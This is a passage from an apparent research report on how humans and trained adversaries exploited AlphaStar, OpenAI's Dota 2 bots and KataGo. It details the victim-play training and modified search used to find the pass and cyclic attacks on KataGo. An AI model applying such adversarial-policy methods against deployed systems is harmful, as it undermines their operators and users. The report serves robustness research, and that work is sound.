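Neither player had much chance to study the opponent. Synced's *GG! DeepMind Struts Its StarCraft Strength; Humans Strike Back* (2019) reports that DeepMind selected the least exploitable combination of five agents in the league, and that a player met a different one in each game. This is a sensible way to use an equilibrium mixture in a game with hidden information, but it also meant that a weakness MaNa noticed in one game might not exist in the next.

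MaNa won an exhibition game that DeepMind broadcast live on 24 January 2019. His opponent was a new AlphaStar prototype that had trained for only seven days and, unlike the earlier agents, had to move a camera around the map to see what was happening.

The Escapist describes how MaNa won. AlphaStar was marching a large army towards MaNa's base when MaNa flew a couple of units into AlphaStar's base and began doing minor damage. AlphaStar turned its whole army round, although it could have left a few defenders at home, or ignored the raid and won with its main attack. MaNa's units flew away as the army arrived, then came back once it had left. AlphaStar fell for this repeatedly, and MaNa used the time to build an army that could beat it. According to *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019), a match report on a StarCraft fan site, AlphaStar had relied on a mass of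 one unit type, the Stalker, and MaNa had scouted this and built Immortals to defeat them.

Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, considers three explanations for the prototype's loss to MaNa. It may have struggled with the camera, it may have needed more training, or all the agents may have had flaws like this that MaNa only now had the chance to use. Korzekwa thinks the first two explain most of the loss. The prototype seemed less able to deal with events on opposite sides of the map, and agents with about as much training had lost 94% of their games against the ones that later beat MaNa.

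Still, the third explanation is hard to rule out. Korzekwa points out that top professionals don't lose tournament matches by making the same obvious mistake over and over. Like the other attacks covered in this report, the raids provoked one specific error from an agent that could not change its policy during the game. But MaNa was an excellent player, so the defeat didn't show that a weak opponent could beat AlphaStar.

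### Did AlphaStar win because it was faster?

StarCraft II rewards speed and accuracy as well as planning. If AlphaStar beat professionals mainly by controlling units faster than a person can, its wins are weaker evidence that its strategy was sound.

DeepMind initially argued that speed did not explain AlphaStar's wins. AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions a minute in the December matches, against 390 for MaNa, and took about 350 milliseconds to react. But averages can be misleading, because people make many unnecessary clicks. Korzekwa examined the busiest five-second periods in recordings of the MaNa games and 15 other games between professionals. Professionals usually peaked at 200 to 350 actions a minute in combat. AlphaStar went over 400 in combat 14 times, with perfect accuracy and no wasted clicks. Korzekwa concluded that it had probably won through speed, though he thought the question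 was harder to settle than many of DeepMind's critics did.

The December agents could also see every visible part of the map at once, while a human player can look closely at only one area at a time.

For the final version, DeepMind changed AlphaStar so that it had to use a camera and could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds. Vinyals and colleagues say this action limit kept its peak rates substantially below those of humans. TLO, who advised on the limits and became one of the paper's co-authors, judged the result fair. Unlike a person, AlphaStar still received exact numbers rather than a picture, and it could target some locations outside the camera view more accurately.

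The limits on its action rate do not seem to have held AlphaStar back much. In the ablations, halving the permitted rate reduced the Elo rating only from 1,540 to 1,536. Removing the limit reduced it to 1,392, possibly because the agent then spent its training on fine control of units instead of learning a range of strategies. TLO told Rock Paper Shotgun that the earlier agents often relied on one unit and one perfectly executed attack, and that strategies became more varied soon after the limits were introduced. Great speed can hide strategic weaknesses because an agent that wins every battle has less need for a good strategy.

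### The anonymous ladder games

The final test took place on Battle.net, the official online service, which pairs players of similar rating. Players could opt in to the chance of facing AlphaStar but weren't told when they were playing it. The results below are from Vinyals and colleagues.

| Race | Rating | Wins in final test |
|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 6,275 | 25 of 30 |
| Terran | 6,048 | 18 of 30 |
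| Zerg | 5,835 | 18 of 30 |

All three of AlphaStar's ratings were at Grandmaster level, the highest league on the service, and above those of 99.8% of ranked players. This is strong evidence that AlphaStar could beat good players who played it like an ordinary opponent. It was weaker than the very best humans, unlike the Go programs that researchers later attacked.

The secrecy made the rating more reliable but the test less useful for finding weaknesses, because someone trying to exploit a program has to know when they are playing it and try different ideas over many games. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the ladder games did not directly measure how well AlphaStar would withstand such attempts.

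Some players identified AlphaStar's accounts anyway. According to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*, they noticed that three accounts had played exactly the same number of games over a similar period. DeepMind stopped that round of testing, which used a version from partway through training, and spread the final games over several accounts to make AlphaStar harder to recognise.

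There were signs that a determined opponent would have found weaknesses to exploit. Korzekwa looked at recordings of ladder games that players believed they had played against AlphaStar, in which the opponent trapped itself behind its own buildings, crowded its army into dangerous bottlenecks and stuck with plans that weren't working. These games came before the final results, and later training may have fixed some of the problems. But even after the final results, DeepMind quoted MaNa as saying "I can still spot some of the system's weaknesses". A commenter in the fan-site discussion *AlphaStar reaches GM in all three races* (2019) listed building walls, dealing with air armies and moving into the late game as weaknesses that an informed player could use. These are observations rather than measured exploits, and a forum comment is weak evidence.

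AlphaStar also played openly, against opponents who knew what they were playing. *AlphaStar Revisited* (2025), a set of notes on a lecture by Vinyals, reports that AlphaStar played visitors to the BlizzCon convention in November 2019, who used standard equipment supplied there. It won four of five games against Serral, a former world champion. That is impressive against an opponent who knew he was facing AlphaStar, but five games on an unfamiliar keyboard left him little time to experiment.

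### Could anyone else train an adversary against it?

Nobody outside DeepMind could train an adversary against the final AlphaStar using what the company published with its results, because that material did not include the trained network. Vinyals and colleagues released pseudocode, details of the network's design and training settings, and recordings of the ladder games.

Even a black-box attacker needs to play the victim repeatedly. AlphaStar played 360 ladder games in total across all its versions, and opponents could not choose when to face it. Recordings of those games can't replace live play because they don't show how AlphaStar would have responded to different moves.

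Researchers have attacked agents trained for small StarCraft battles, but those agents control only a few units and have no base to defend or economy to run. An outsider who wanted to attack something like the full AlphaStar would first have to train a replacement from the published description, and any weakness found in the replacement might not exist in the original. DeepMind's league used 32 of Google's specialised AI processors for each of its 12 agents, so repeating that training would take 384 processors for 44 days.

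## How did human players beat OpenAI's Dota 2 agents?

OpenAI twice invited the public to beat its Dota 2 agents. In 2017, players found several tricks that worked against a bot that had just beaten top professionals. In 2019, only 29 of 3,193 teams beat its successor, OpenAI Five, but one of those teams won ten games using the same plan each time. Unlike AlphaStar's opponents on the ladder, these players knew they were facing an AI and could try to exploit it.

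### How Dota 2 works

Each Dota 2 player controls one character, called a hero. Two teams of five start from bases in opposite corners of the map, and a team wins by destroying the Ancient, a building in the enemy base. Three paths, called lanes, connect the bases, and towers defend each lane. Weak computer-controlled soldiers called creeps march down the lanes and attack whatever they meet. Players earn gold, mostly by killing creeps and enemy heroes, and spend it on items that strengthen their hero.

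Some tournaments also include one-against-one matches. A player wins these by killing the other hero twice or by destroying a tower.

### The 2017 bot

OpenAI began with the one-against-one game. The bot described in OpenAI's *Dota 2* (2017) learned by self-play, without using search or imitating human games, and played under standard tournament rules. According to OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017), it played six current or former professionals during the week of The International, that year's world championship. It beat Blitz 3–0, CC&C 3–0, Arteezy 10–0 and SumaiL, the top one-against-one player, 6–0. It then beat Dendi, a former world champion, 2–0 on the main stage.

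The sixth opponent, Pajkatt, lost 2–1, winning his one game by buying a magic wand unusually early. He lured the bot into a fight it seemed likely to win, then used the wand and other items to heal. The bot was usually good at judging who would win a fight, but it had never faced an opponent with an early wand, because in training it and its copies bought items from a fixed list of a few dozen combinations. Pajkatt's combination wasn't on the list, and OpenAI then added it.

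Two days later, a newer version had developed a habit of losing a lot of health at the start of the game. OpenAI worked out that it was baiting its own copies into attacking too aggressively. More self-play removed the habit, because the copies had a reason to punish it and learned not to take the bait. Self-play could not correct a weakness to early wands in this way if no copy ever bought a wand early.

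OpenAI then set up the bot at the championship venue and let people try to beat it by any means they liked. They played more than 1,000 games and found three kinds of exploit:

- **Pulling creeps.** The player repeatedly got the bot's newly arrived creeps to chase them. Eventually dozens of creeps were following the player around the map, and the bot's tower fell.
- **Buying speed.** Two cheap items, an orb of venom and a wind lace, made the player's hero much faster than the bot's. This allowed a quick first kill, and the player then had to use the early lead to get a second.
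- **Landing early spells.** The player killed the bot at the very start by hitting it with three to five spells in quick succession. This took a lot of skill, and the players who managed it were highly rated.

Pulling creeps is the closest of these exploits to an adversarial policy, since it avoids fighting the bot altogether. OpenAI said the exploits worked because the bot could be confused by situations very different from those it had seen, and expected to fix them much as it had fixed the wand problem. But that kind of fix only works once someone has found the exploit. OpenAI recognised that the five-against-five game would need an agent that could handle strange situations it had never seen.

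In a blog post on the Dota 2 matches, Irpan (2019) gives no win rate for the public games, so it's unclear how reliably the players' tricks beat the bot. Irpan also notes that the public played against an older version of the bot than the best one available.

### How OpenAI Five trained

OpenAI Five used five copies of one neural network, each controlling a hero. The copies had no separate channel for communicating, but each received almost the same information about the game. Early in training, Berner and colleagues rewarded each hero mostly for its own achievements, such as earning gold or killing an enemy. They gradually shifted each hero's reward towards an equal share of the team's total, which encouraged the heroes to cooperate.

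OpenAI trained the agent with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning method. PPO makes an action more likely if the game then goes better than the value network predicted, and less likely if it goes worse. It also limits how much a single update can change the policy. OpenAI (2019) estimates that the agent played about 45,000 years of Dota 2 against itself over ten months.

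As described earlier, one game in five was against an older version of the agent. Each old version had a score q, and the chance of choosing it was proportional to e^q. When the current agent beat old version i, that version's score fell by

0.01 ÷ (N × pᵢ),

where N is the number of old versions and pᵢ is the chance of choosing version i. When the old version won, its score stayed the same. Dividing by pᵢ gives rarely chosen versions a bigger drop for each defeat, so that over many games a version's score falls in proportion to how often the agent beats it. Old versions that still win some games therefore come up more often. This resembles AlphaStar's way of choosing opponents, but OpenAI Five had no exploiters, so nothing in its training was looking specifically for its weaknesses.

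OpenAI tried to make the agent robust by randomising the training games. Heroes started with random changes to their health, speed, level and gold. Each team got a random set of heroes, and the agents sometimes bought unusual items. OpenAI (2018) had seen signs that this helped with an earlier bot. One test player kept beating that bot until the researchers increased the randomisation, and then began to lose. But this was only one player, and the bot may have improved for other reasons.

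All five heroes would also gather in one lane and fight whoever came, which won fights but gave up the gold in the other two lanes. To stop this, Berner and colleagues began assigning heroes to lanes at random and penalising them for leaving, though this made little difference in a later test.

OpenAI Five never played the full version of Dota 2. Its matches limited both teams to 17 of the 117 heroes and excluded a few items and effects that let a player control several units at once. These restrictions ruled out some possible ways of exploiting the agent. Hand-written rules, not the network, determined which items the agent bought, which abilities it improved and how it used the courier, a unit that carries items from the shop to the heroes.

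### The professional matches

Berner and colleagues list the agent's main matches against strong human teams, including some that OpenAI held in private.

| Date | Opponent | OpenAI Five's wins |
|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2018 | Commentators and former professionals | 2 of 3 |
| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret, in private | 1 of 3 |
| 22–23 August 2018 | paiN Gaming and a team of Chinese stars, at The International | 0 of 2 |
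| 5 October 2018 | Team Lithium, in private | 3 of 3 |
| 16 January 2019 | SG Esports, in private | 4 of 4 |
| 1 February 2019 | Alliance, in private | 3 of 3 |
| 13 April 2019 | OG, the reigning world champions | 2 of 2 |

The loss on 5 August provides little information about how the agent played, because OpenAI let the audience choose the agent's heroes for the last game, and the audience deliberately chose a bad combination (OpenAI, 2018). Before play began, OpenAI Five estimated its chance of winning at 2.9%. This handicapped the agent directly, like the attacks on KataGo that Wang and colleagues rejected for tampering with the board.

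OpenAI's agent lost both of its games at The International in 2018. In *The International 2018* (2018), OpenAI says that the agent had a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of each game. Six days before the event, OpenAI had started training the agent with a single courier for the whole team, which enemies could kill. Until then, each hero had its own courier that couldn't be killed, and the steady supply of healing items they delivered let the agent attack almost constantly. OpenAI didn't think this change caused the losses, and blamed too little training, software bugs and the agent's remaining hand-written rules.

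The agent's style probably mattered too. Berner and colleagues say that earlier versions preferred large group fights to gathering resources. These versions often won within 20 minutes if they got ahead, but they fell far behind opponents who avoided early fights, and had no way to recover. The August results fit this description, since OpenAI Five beat Team Secret in 17 minutes, while its four losses to professional teams that month lasted 39 to 52 minutes. PC Gamer's *Open AI bots fall to human Dota 2 players at The International* reports that both winning teams at the championship also sometimes trapped the agent's heroes in places they failed to escape from.

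By April 2019, OpenAI Five had received eight times as much training computation, and it beat OG 2–0 in games of 38 and 21 minutes. WIN.gg's *OpenAI Five dominate reigning Dota 2 champions OG, threaten humanity* reports that OG chose its first line-up to target what it saw as the AI's weaknesses, including early ambushes. But two games gave OG little time to test ideas. Afterwards, OG's captain, N0tail, said in an interview quoted by Irpan that the team would win at least one game out of five, and would win very reliably if it could play 50.

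### The public Arena

Five days after the agent beat OG, OpenAI let anyone play against it. The event, OpenAI Five Arena, ran from the evening of 18 April to the end of 21 April 2019. One aim was to find out whether people could exploit the agent or reliably beat it. The agent didn't learn during the event, according to WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena*, so a team that found a weakness could use it again.

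OpenAI Five won 7,215 of 7,257 competitive games, or 99.4%. Berner and colleagues counted the 3,140 abandoned games as wins for the agent. Some people left as soon as they saw which heroes they had to play with. Without the abandoned games, the win rate was 99.0%.

It took 459 games for anyone to beat the agent, according to GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*. The first winners were Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand. Most later winners were also very good. GamesBeat reports that the 115 players who beat the agent had an average rating of 6,500, and OpenAI had earlier put the 99th percentile at 5,500.

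Few teams beat the agent more than once. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reports that one team won ten of the 42 games the agent lost. The other 28 winning teams shared the remaining 32 wins, so at most four of them won more than once.

The team with ten wins used a consistent method, according to the esports site ONE Esports. Its players spread out across the lanes and avoided group fights. They killed the agent's creeps before they could reach the human base, because buildings in Dota 2 are much harder to damage when the attackers have no creeps nearby. They used invisibility to escape ambushes and to attack buildings and then leave. They also bought items that do extra damage to buildings. Once the agent's Ancient was exposed, they destroyed it quickly because the agent was slow to defend it.

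This strategy exploited a preference for group fights that the agent had shown from early in training. A team with an even chance in each game would win ten in a row only about once in a thousand attempts, so this team could probably beat OpenAI Five most of the time. The team still had to play well to carry out the plan, unlike the humanoid adversaries that won by lying on the ground.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, said that more training could teach the agent to handle invisibility but could not fix its hand-written parts. That may be true, but the agent had already had a long time to learn this through self-play. PC Gamer's *How the OpenAI Five tore apart a team of Dota 2 pros* had noted its trouble with invisibility in August 2018, eight months before the Arena. A likely reason is that the copies it trained against rarely used invisibility well enough to exploit this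 weakness.

### What the Arena could reveal

Brockman also said nobody in the Arena had found the kind of easy exploit that works on hand-programmed bots. The results support this. Thousands of people tried, and players compared notes on Reddit and Discord. The 2017 bot had lost to several tricks in just over 1,000 games, so OpenAI Five was probably harder to exploit, at least by methods that people could think of and carry out.

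But the 99.4% win rate is an average over whichever teams chose to play, so even a very effective exploit hardly lowers it if few people use it. Without the ten wins by the most successful team, the agent's win rate would have been 99.6%. The average team played only about two games, far fewer than the 50 that N0tail thought OG would need.

The Arena also involved far less play than a trained attacker can use to search for weaknesses. If all 7,257 games had lasted a full 45 minutes, they would have totaled about seven and a half months of play. OpenAI Five averaged 250 years of play a day in training, a rate that would cover the same amount in under four minutes. People learn much more from each game than a neural network does, but they also tend to try plans that make sense to them. In Go, people later beat KataGo with a very odd strategy, but only after a trained adversary had found it.

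OpenAI Five lost fewer than one in a hundred Arena games to the public, but this record is a poor measure of its exploitability. Starting in May 2019, Berner and colleagues trained a new agent, called Rerun, from scratch with the final version of their code. After two months and about a fifth of the original training computation, Rerun won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five. On the scale used earlier for KataGo, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, OpenAI Five's exploitability was therefore at least about 0.96, close to the maximum of 1.

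Rerun was a stronger player that had learned by ordinary self-play, so its wins don't show that a weak opponent could also have beaten OpenAI Five. Testing that would have required training an adversary against a frozen copy of the agent, which the players in the Arena didn't have.

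## How did a weak opponent learn to beat a superhuman Go program?

Wang and colleagues trained small neural networks to beat KataGo by having them play up to a million games against frozen copies of it. One adversary learned to make KataGo pass too early, but this tactic stopped working once KataGo searched even a little. After the researchers blocked the tactic, a new adversary learned to capture large rings of KataGo's stones. It won most of its games even when KataGo used ten million search visits per move.

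### Why KataGo looked hard to exploit

KataGo is a free, open-source Go program that David Wu first released in 2019. It learned by playing against itself, starting from random moves and without studying human games. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), Wu reported that KataGo overtook Facebook's program ELF OpenGo after 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors (GPUs). Facebook had used 2,000 GPUs for about two weeks, roughly 50 times as much computation.

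Some of this efficiency came from more detailed feedback. A program trained only on wins and losses gets one piece of information per game. KataGo's network also learns to predict the final score and who will own each point on the board, so if it gets one corner wrong, training can correct its predictions for that corner.

Volunteers have supplied most of the computing power for KataGo's training since late 2020. The training site now lists more than 106 million games from 1,520 contributors. The network that Wang and colleagues attacked, the strongest with a reliable rating in 2022, had taken at least 15,881 GPU-days to train. (A GPU-day here means one day's work by a V100, a GPU that many AI researchers used at the time.) Wang and colleagues estimate that the network played like a weak professional without search, and that with more than 128 visits per move it played better than any human.

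KataGo has become stronger since then. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) describes a July 2026 match in which Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone head start. In the deciding game, Shin had five hours, while KataGo had to play each move within 20 seconds. Most people in the Go world had still expected Shin to win one game at best.

Wang and colleagues chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. Self-play should already have exposed any easily found weakness, and search can correct the network's mistakes. Wu had also fixed several common failings of Go programs by hand. For example, programs often misread ladders, zigzag chases that can run across the board for dozens of moves, so KataGo calculates ladders separately and feeds the result to its network. Enthusiasts and professionals had been using KataGo for three years,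 and as far as the researchers know, nobody had exploited either of the weaknesses they later found.

### Training against a frozen opponent

The researchers reused most of KataGo's training program but replaced self-play with victim-play, which works like this:

1. The adversary plays complete games against a frozen version of KataGo.
2. The researchers keep the training data from the adversary's turns and discard the data from KataGo's, because the adversary should learn to beat KataGo rather than imitate it.
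3. The adversary's policy and value networks learn from this data in the same way as KataGo's do in self-play.
4. Once the adversary wins often enough, a stronger version of KataGo takes over as the victim.

The adversary's network started with random weights. Copying KataGo's weights would have required more than gray-box access, and it might have produced only a slightly better Go player. Random weights made the adversary more likely to find something KataGo had never encountered. The network was also small, and running it once took about 2% of the computation needed for the largest victim's network.

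However, a random player never beats a strong opponent. KataGo's additional predictions help because even a lost game shows which parts of the board each player ended up owning. The researchers also used a curriculum, a series of victims of increasing strength. KataGo's old networks, called checkpoints, are public, so the adversary could start against an early one and move on to later ones. Once it could beat the strongest network playing without search, the researchers let the victim search, starting with two visits per move and roughly doubling the number at each stage.

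They trained two main adversaries in this way. The names refer to how each one wins.

| | Pass adversary | Cyclic adversary |
|---|---|---|
| First victim | Checkpoint 127, no search | Checkpoint 39, no search |
| Last victim | Strongest network, no search | Strongest network, 131,072 visits |
| Stages in the curriculum | 6 | 28 |
| Win rate needed to move on | 50% | 50%, rising to 75% once the victim searched |
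| Games played in training | 91,800 | 1.01 million |
| Computation | 20.4 GPU-days | 2,223 GPU-days |
| Share of KataGo's training computation | 0.13% | 14% |

The cyclic adversary played less than 2% as many games in training as KataGo had, but used 14% as much computation, because each game against a victim that searches deeply takes a lot of computation. Both percentages may be slightly too high, since the figure for KataGo's training is a minimum.

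### Looking ahead with the victim's own network

In self-play, a program can use its own network to predict its opponent's replies, because the opponent is a copy of itself. This method would fail for an adversary whose opponent plays nothing like it, so Wang and colleagues changed the tree search to use the adversary's network for the adversary's moves and KataGo's network for KataGo's.

For example, the adversary might have a choice between playing a safe move and setting a trap that KataGo could easily defend against.

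```
Adversary to move: use the adversary's network
|
|-- Safe move: adversary's chance of winning = 0.05
|
|-- Trap
    KataGo to move: QUERY KATAGO'S NETWORK HERE
    |
    |-- Defend (probability 0.10):
    |       adversary's chance of winning = 0.02
    |
    |-- Play elsewhere (probability 0.90):
            adversary's chance of winning = 0.90
```

An ordinary search looks for the opponent's best reply. With more visits, it concentrates on the defence, so the value of the trap falls towards 0.02 and the program plays the safe move.

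The adversarial search begins each pass in the usual way, by choosing the adversary's move with the highest score. Suppose it chooses the trap. The program then runs KataGo's network on the resulting position and draws a reply at random according to the probabilities the network gives. Nine times out of ten, KataGo plays elsewhere. The adversary's value network evaluates the new position, and the result goes into the average for the trap. Over many passes that average approaches

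0.10 × 0.02 + 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.812,

so the adversary sets the trap. This would be a terrible move against a good human player, but it is a very good one against this particular opponent.

The researchers call this the sampling version of the search. It predicts KataGo's moves almost perfectly when KataGo plays without search, but its predictions can be wrong when KataGo searches. If searching always led KataGo to find the defence, the trap would be worth only 0.02, and the adversary would be making a serious mistake.

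The recursive version avoids this by running a complete KataGo search wherever the tree reaches a position with KataGo to move. In the example, that search would find the defence, and the adversary would play the safe move instead. But an adversary making 600 visits against a KataGo that makes 4,096 would need about 2.5 million simulated visits (600 × 4,096) for each move, so the researchers trained with the sampling version and used the recursive one only in some of their tests.

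### The pass attack

The pass adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo's strongest network playing without search. The adversary secures one corner of the board and lets KataGo surround the rest, but leaves some weak stones scattered around KataGo's area. KataGo could easily capture these stones but passes instead. The adversary then passes too, which ends the game. The adversary scores its corner, but the empty points in KataGo's area count for neither player because they touch stones of both colours.

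KataGo's network misjudged these positions badly. KataGo passed and lost in 247 of 250 sampled games, and won the three in which it did not pass. After KataGo's last move, its value network always put its chance of winning above 99.5%, and on average it predicted a win by about 134 points when KataGo was about to lose by an average of 86. The adversary's much smaller network predicted the results almost exactly, so the positions were not inherently hard for a neural network to judge.

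This weakness was fairly easy to find. A simple script that played random moves near the edge of the board won 45% of its games as White against the same network without search, though it usually won only because of komi.

A little search stopped the pass attack. When KataGo made eight visits per move, the adversary won 15% of games with the sampling search and 88% with the recursive one. At 16 visits even the recursive search won only 8%, and at 32 visits the attack failed completely. The first version of the paper reported a win rate above 80% at 64 visits, but the researchers later repeated their tests with settings closer to those of ordinary matches and got these much lower win rates.

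### Did KataGo really lose those games?

Many Go players thought the pass attack depended on a technicality, since KataGo would have won easily under human scoring. In *adversarial policies beat professional level go ais*, a 2022 discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter argued that KataGo was doing what its users want, because people find it annoying when a program keeps playing to capture stones that are obviously dead.

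KataGo has settings that make it pass sooner for human opponents, but Wang and colleagues turned them off. They scored the games under a form of the Tromp-Taylor rules that was at least as common as any other ruleset in KataGo's training. KataGo's network also receives the rules as input, so it had the information it needed to play correctly under them.

Another commenter pointed out that KataGo's training rules exempt a player from capturing enemy stones inside territory that is pass-alive, meaning that the opponent could never take it even if its owner passed on every turn. The commenter thought this made the attack unfair, but withdrew the objection after checking the published games. KataGo's territory in those games wasn't pass-alive, so passing would have lost under its training rules too. KataGo also stopped passing when it searched more deeply, which it would not have done if passing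 had been correct under the rules it was using.

A better objection from the same discussion is that KataGo's network is meant to suggest moves for the search to check, not to play alone, and the search corrects this mistake almost immediately. According to one participant, Wu could reproduce the early passing with the network alone but not with even a small amount of search. The objection seems fair. The pass attack found a real fault in KataGo's network, but one that hardly mattered to anyone using the program normally.

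### Patching the pass

The researchers then changed KataGo's code to block the attack. The patched program cannot pass until its only legal moves are inside its own pass-alive territory. According to *Pass attack*, a page on the project's website, they did this to keep new adversaries from getting stuck on the same trick.

The pass adversary lost all 1,000 of its games against the patched program. The patch weakened KataGo slightly, since the patched version won 46% of its games against the original, both without search and with 2,048 visits.

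The patch also introduced a new weakness. Sometimes two opposing groups reach a standoff, called a seki, in which whoever plays first loses stones. Both players should leave it alone, but a program that isn't allowed to pass may have no other move. Wang and colleagues trained another adversary, starting from an early KataGo checkpoint, and it learned to set up these standoffs. It beat the patched program but lost to the original. They therefore had to check whether any attack found by training against the patched program also worked on the original.

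### The cyclic attack

The cyclic adversary passed that test. These are its results against the original, unpatched KataGo, with the adversary making 600 visits per move throughout.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

The adversary won 95.7% of games against the patched version of KataGo at 4,096 visits. The scoring rules make no difference to this result, because the adversary captures KataGo's stones and wins by a clear margin.

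The last two results are less precise than the others. A 72% win rate over 50 games is compatible with a true rate from about 58% to 84%. KataGo also had to run many parts of its search in parallel to finish these games in a reasonable time, which makes each visit slightly less useful. Still, ten million visits take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer, and the adversary made fewer than one visit for every 16,000 of KataGo's.

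An earlier version of the adversary, trained with 7.6% as much computation as KataGo, already won 94% of games against the patched program at 4,096 visits.

Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied how the attack developed. At first the adversary beat an early KataGo checkpoint through a variety of captures that followed no clear plan. After about 220 million training steps, it had learned to build a large KataGo group with few liberties and surround it with single stones that KataGo could capture at any time. KataGo's strongest network often left this group undefended and lost all of it, but only when it played without search. By 270 million steps, most of the captured groups were rings. Only near 500 million steps had the adversary learned to set traps that took longer to close, and it then began to win consistently against KataGo with 4,096 visits.

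Meanwhile, the early checkpoint became harder for the adversary to beat. Pelrine attributes this to the weaker version of KataGo playing many unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do, some of which happen to save the group. The stronger network plays fewer of these moves, which in this case leaves it more exposed.

### How a cyclic game unfolds

*Game analysis*, another page on the project's website, follows a typical game. KataGo, with the passing patch and 1,600 visits per move, played Black against a slightly earlier version of the cyclic adversary.

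The adversary started so badly that by move 9 KataGo estimated its own chance of winning at over 90%. A strong human in KataGo's position would also have had a large advantage. At move 20 the adversary began to build a small, square group that looked dead by normal standards. Elsewhere it played mostly near the edges and let KataGo dominate the centre. Pelrine suspects that this helps the adversary later, because KataGo tends not to answer moves in areas where it is already strong.

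KataGo's stones around the small group joined up to form a ring. Starting at move 74, the adversary surrounded the ring from the outside over more than 100 moves. The ring was now caught between the adversary's stones inside and outside it, and it was running out of liberties. The small group had looked dead because KataGo surrounded it, but it would survive if the adversary captured the ring first.

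KataGo could have saved the ring at any time before move 189, and would then have won by a huge margin. Pelrine thinks even someone who had played Go for only a few months might have found the right move. KataGo did not find it, and after move 189 it could no longer save the ring. The game continued for another 109 moves, and the adversary won by 83.5 points.

In most games that KataGo loses this way, its estimated chance of winning stays above 99% until late in the game. Often it collapses only one move before the capture. In other games it swings back and forth, as in this one, where KataGo was making 4,096 visits:

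| Move | KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 248 | 91% |
| 250 | Below 1% |
| 254 | Above 99% |
| 266 | Below 1% |
| 268 | 99% |
| 272 | Below 1% |

The adversary captured the ring on move 273. Rings like this are rare in ordinary games, and KataGo's network seems to estimate their safety incorrectly.

The adversary usually wins or loses by a very large margin because it gives up most of the board to set the trap. *Cyclic attack*, also on the project's website, lists eight sample games against KataGo with ten million visits. The adversary won six of them by between 89.5 and 167.5 points, and lost the other two by 127.5 and 282.5. The strategy also needs a large enough board. On boards smaller than 12×12, the adversary didn't build the rings or win any games when KataGo made 8,192 visits.

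### Does more search protect KataGo?

More search helps, as the falling win rates show, and in theory unlimited search would remove the problem. To test how much a realistic amount helps, Wang and colleagues took ten positions from games KataGo had lost, each from KataGo's last chance to save the ring. KataGo had chosen a losing move in all ten with 1,600 visits, but with 500,000 it found a winning move in eight.

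But those games came from an earlier adversary that had trained only against victims making up to 256 visits. The final adversary trained against much deeper search and learned to set longer traps. In games against KataGo with ten million visits, about 8.4 moves passed on average between KataGo's last chance to prevent the capture and the capture itself, compared with about 6.4 in the games with 1,600 visits.

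If there were ten plausible choices at each turn, searching two moves deeper would mean considering 100 times as many sequences. KataGo's search skips most unpromising moves, so the real increase is smaller, but the difficulty remains. The value network keeps rating the ring as safe, so little prompts the search to go deeper until it reaches the capture.

The researchers then took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with one million visits, and let it make a billion visits on each. It still chose a losing move in all five. Because the positions all came from defeats, the result doesn't give a failure rate for KataGo in general. It does show that KataGo can fall for some of the adversary's traps even with far more search than is practical in a normal game.

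KataGo's wins at high visit counts also overstate its resistance to the attack. The adversary lost nine of its 50 games against KataGo with one million visits, but Pelrine found that it had been winning five of those nine until it let a trapped ring of stones escape. This happened partly because the adversary's sampling search predicted KataGo's replies as if KataGo did not search, and so underestimated how well it would defend.

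In all five positions, the recursive search found the correct move once it simulated enough of KataGo's search. Ten simulated visits were enough in two positions, while the hardest took 100,000. If the adversary had won all five games, its win rate would have been 92% instead of 82%. The researchers didn't replay the games to see whether it would have won, but the measured win rates probably understate how vulnerable KataGo was.

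KataGo may also survive without recognising the threat. Pelrine looked at ten games that an earlier cyclic adversary lost to patched KataGo at 1,600 visits. The adversary built a ring, or something very close to one, in every game. In four, it could have captured the ring but made a mistake. In the other six, KataGo broke through the surrounding stones, but mostly with moves that a program with a large lead might have played anyway.

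### Why this is an exploit and not stronger play

The win rates alone can't rule out that the cyclic adversary had become a better Go player than KataGo. Its training took 2,223 GPU-days, which is enough computation to train a superhuman player in the ordinary way. The original KataGo had needed less than a quarter of that to overtake ELF OpenGo, a program that had won all 20 of its games against leading professionals.

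A novice, Tony Wang, beat the adversary. A player strong enough to beat KataGo at normal Go would easily beat a novice, so the adversary must have been exploiting something specific to KataGo. According to *Human games*, on the project's website, Wang played the cyclic adversary twice and won by 36.5 and 65.5 points. He also beat the pass adversary twice, by more than 250 points each time.

During these games the adversary still used KataGo's network to predict its opponent's replies. A novice plays very differently from KataGo, so the adversary might have done better with more accurate predictions. The researchers doubt that it would have won, because their adversaries often struggle even against other versions of KataGo. For example, the pass adversary eventually won almost every game against the strongest network, while its win rate against an older checkpoint fell to about 22%.

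The effect of giving the adversary more search also suggests that it had learned an exploit. KataGo gets steadily stronger with more visits, as Go programs normally do. The cyclic adversary did best against the patched KataGo when it used 128 to 600 visits itself, and using more than 600 brought no improvement and may have made it worse. It had mainly learned a plan for trapping one opponent, and the plan was simple enough that Pelrine could learn it from the game records and beat KataGo without a computer's help.

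## Can people use the attack, and does it work on other Go programs?

People can use the cyclic attack, and it works on several programs besides KataGo. Pelrine, the researchers' Go expert, used it to beat a top KataGo bot in 14 of 15 games. The adversary also won a few games against two programs it had never trained on.

### The adversary against other programs

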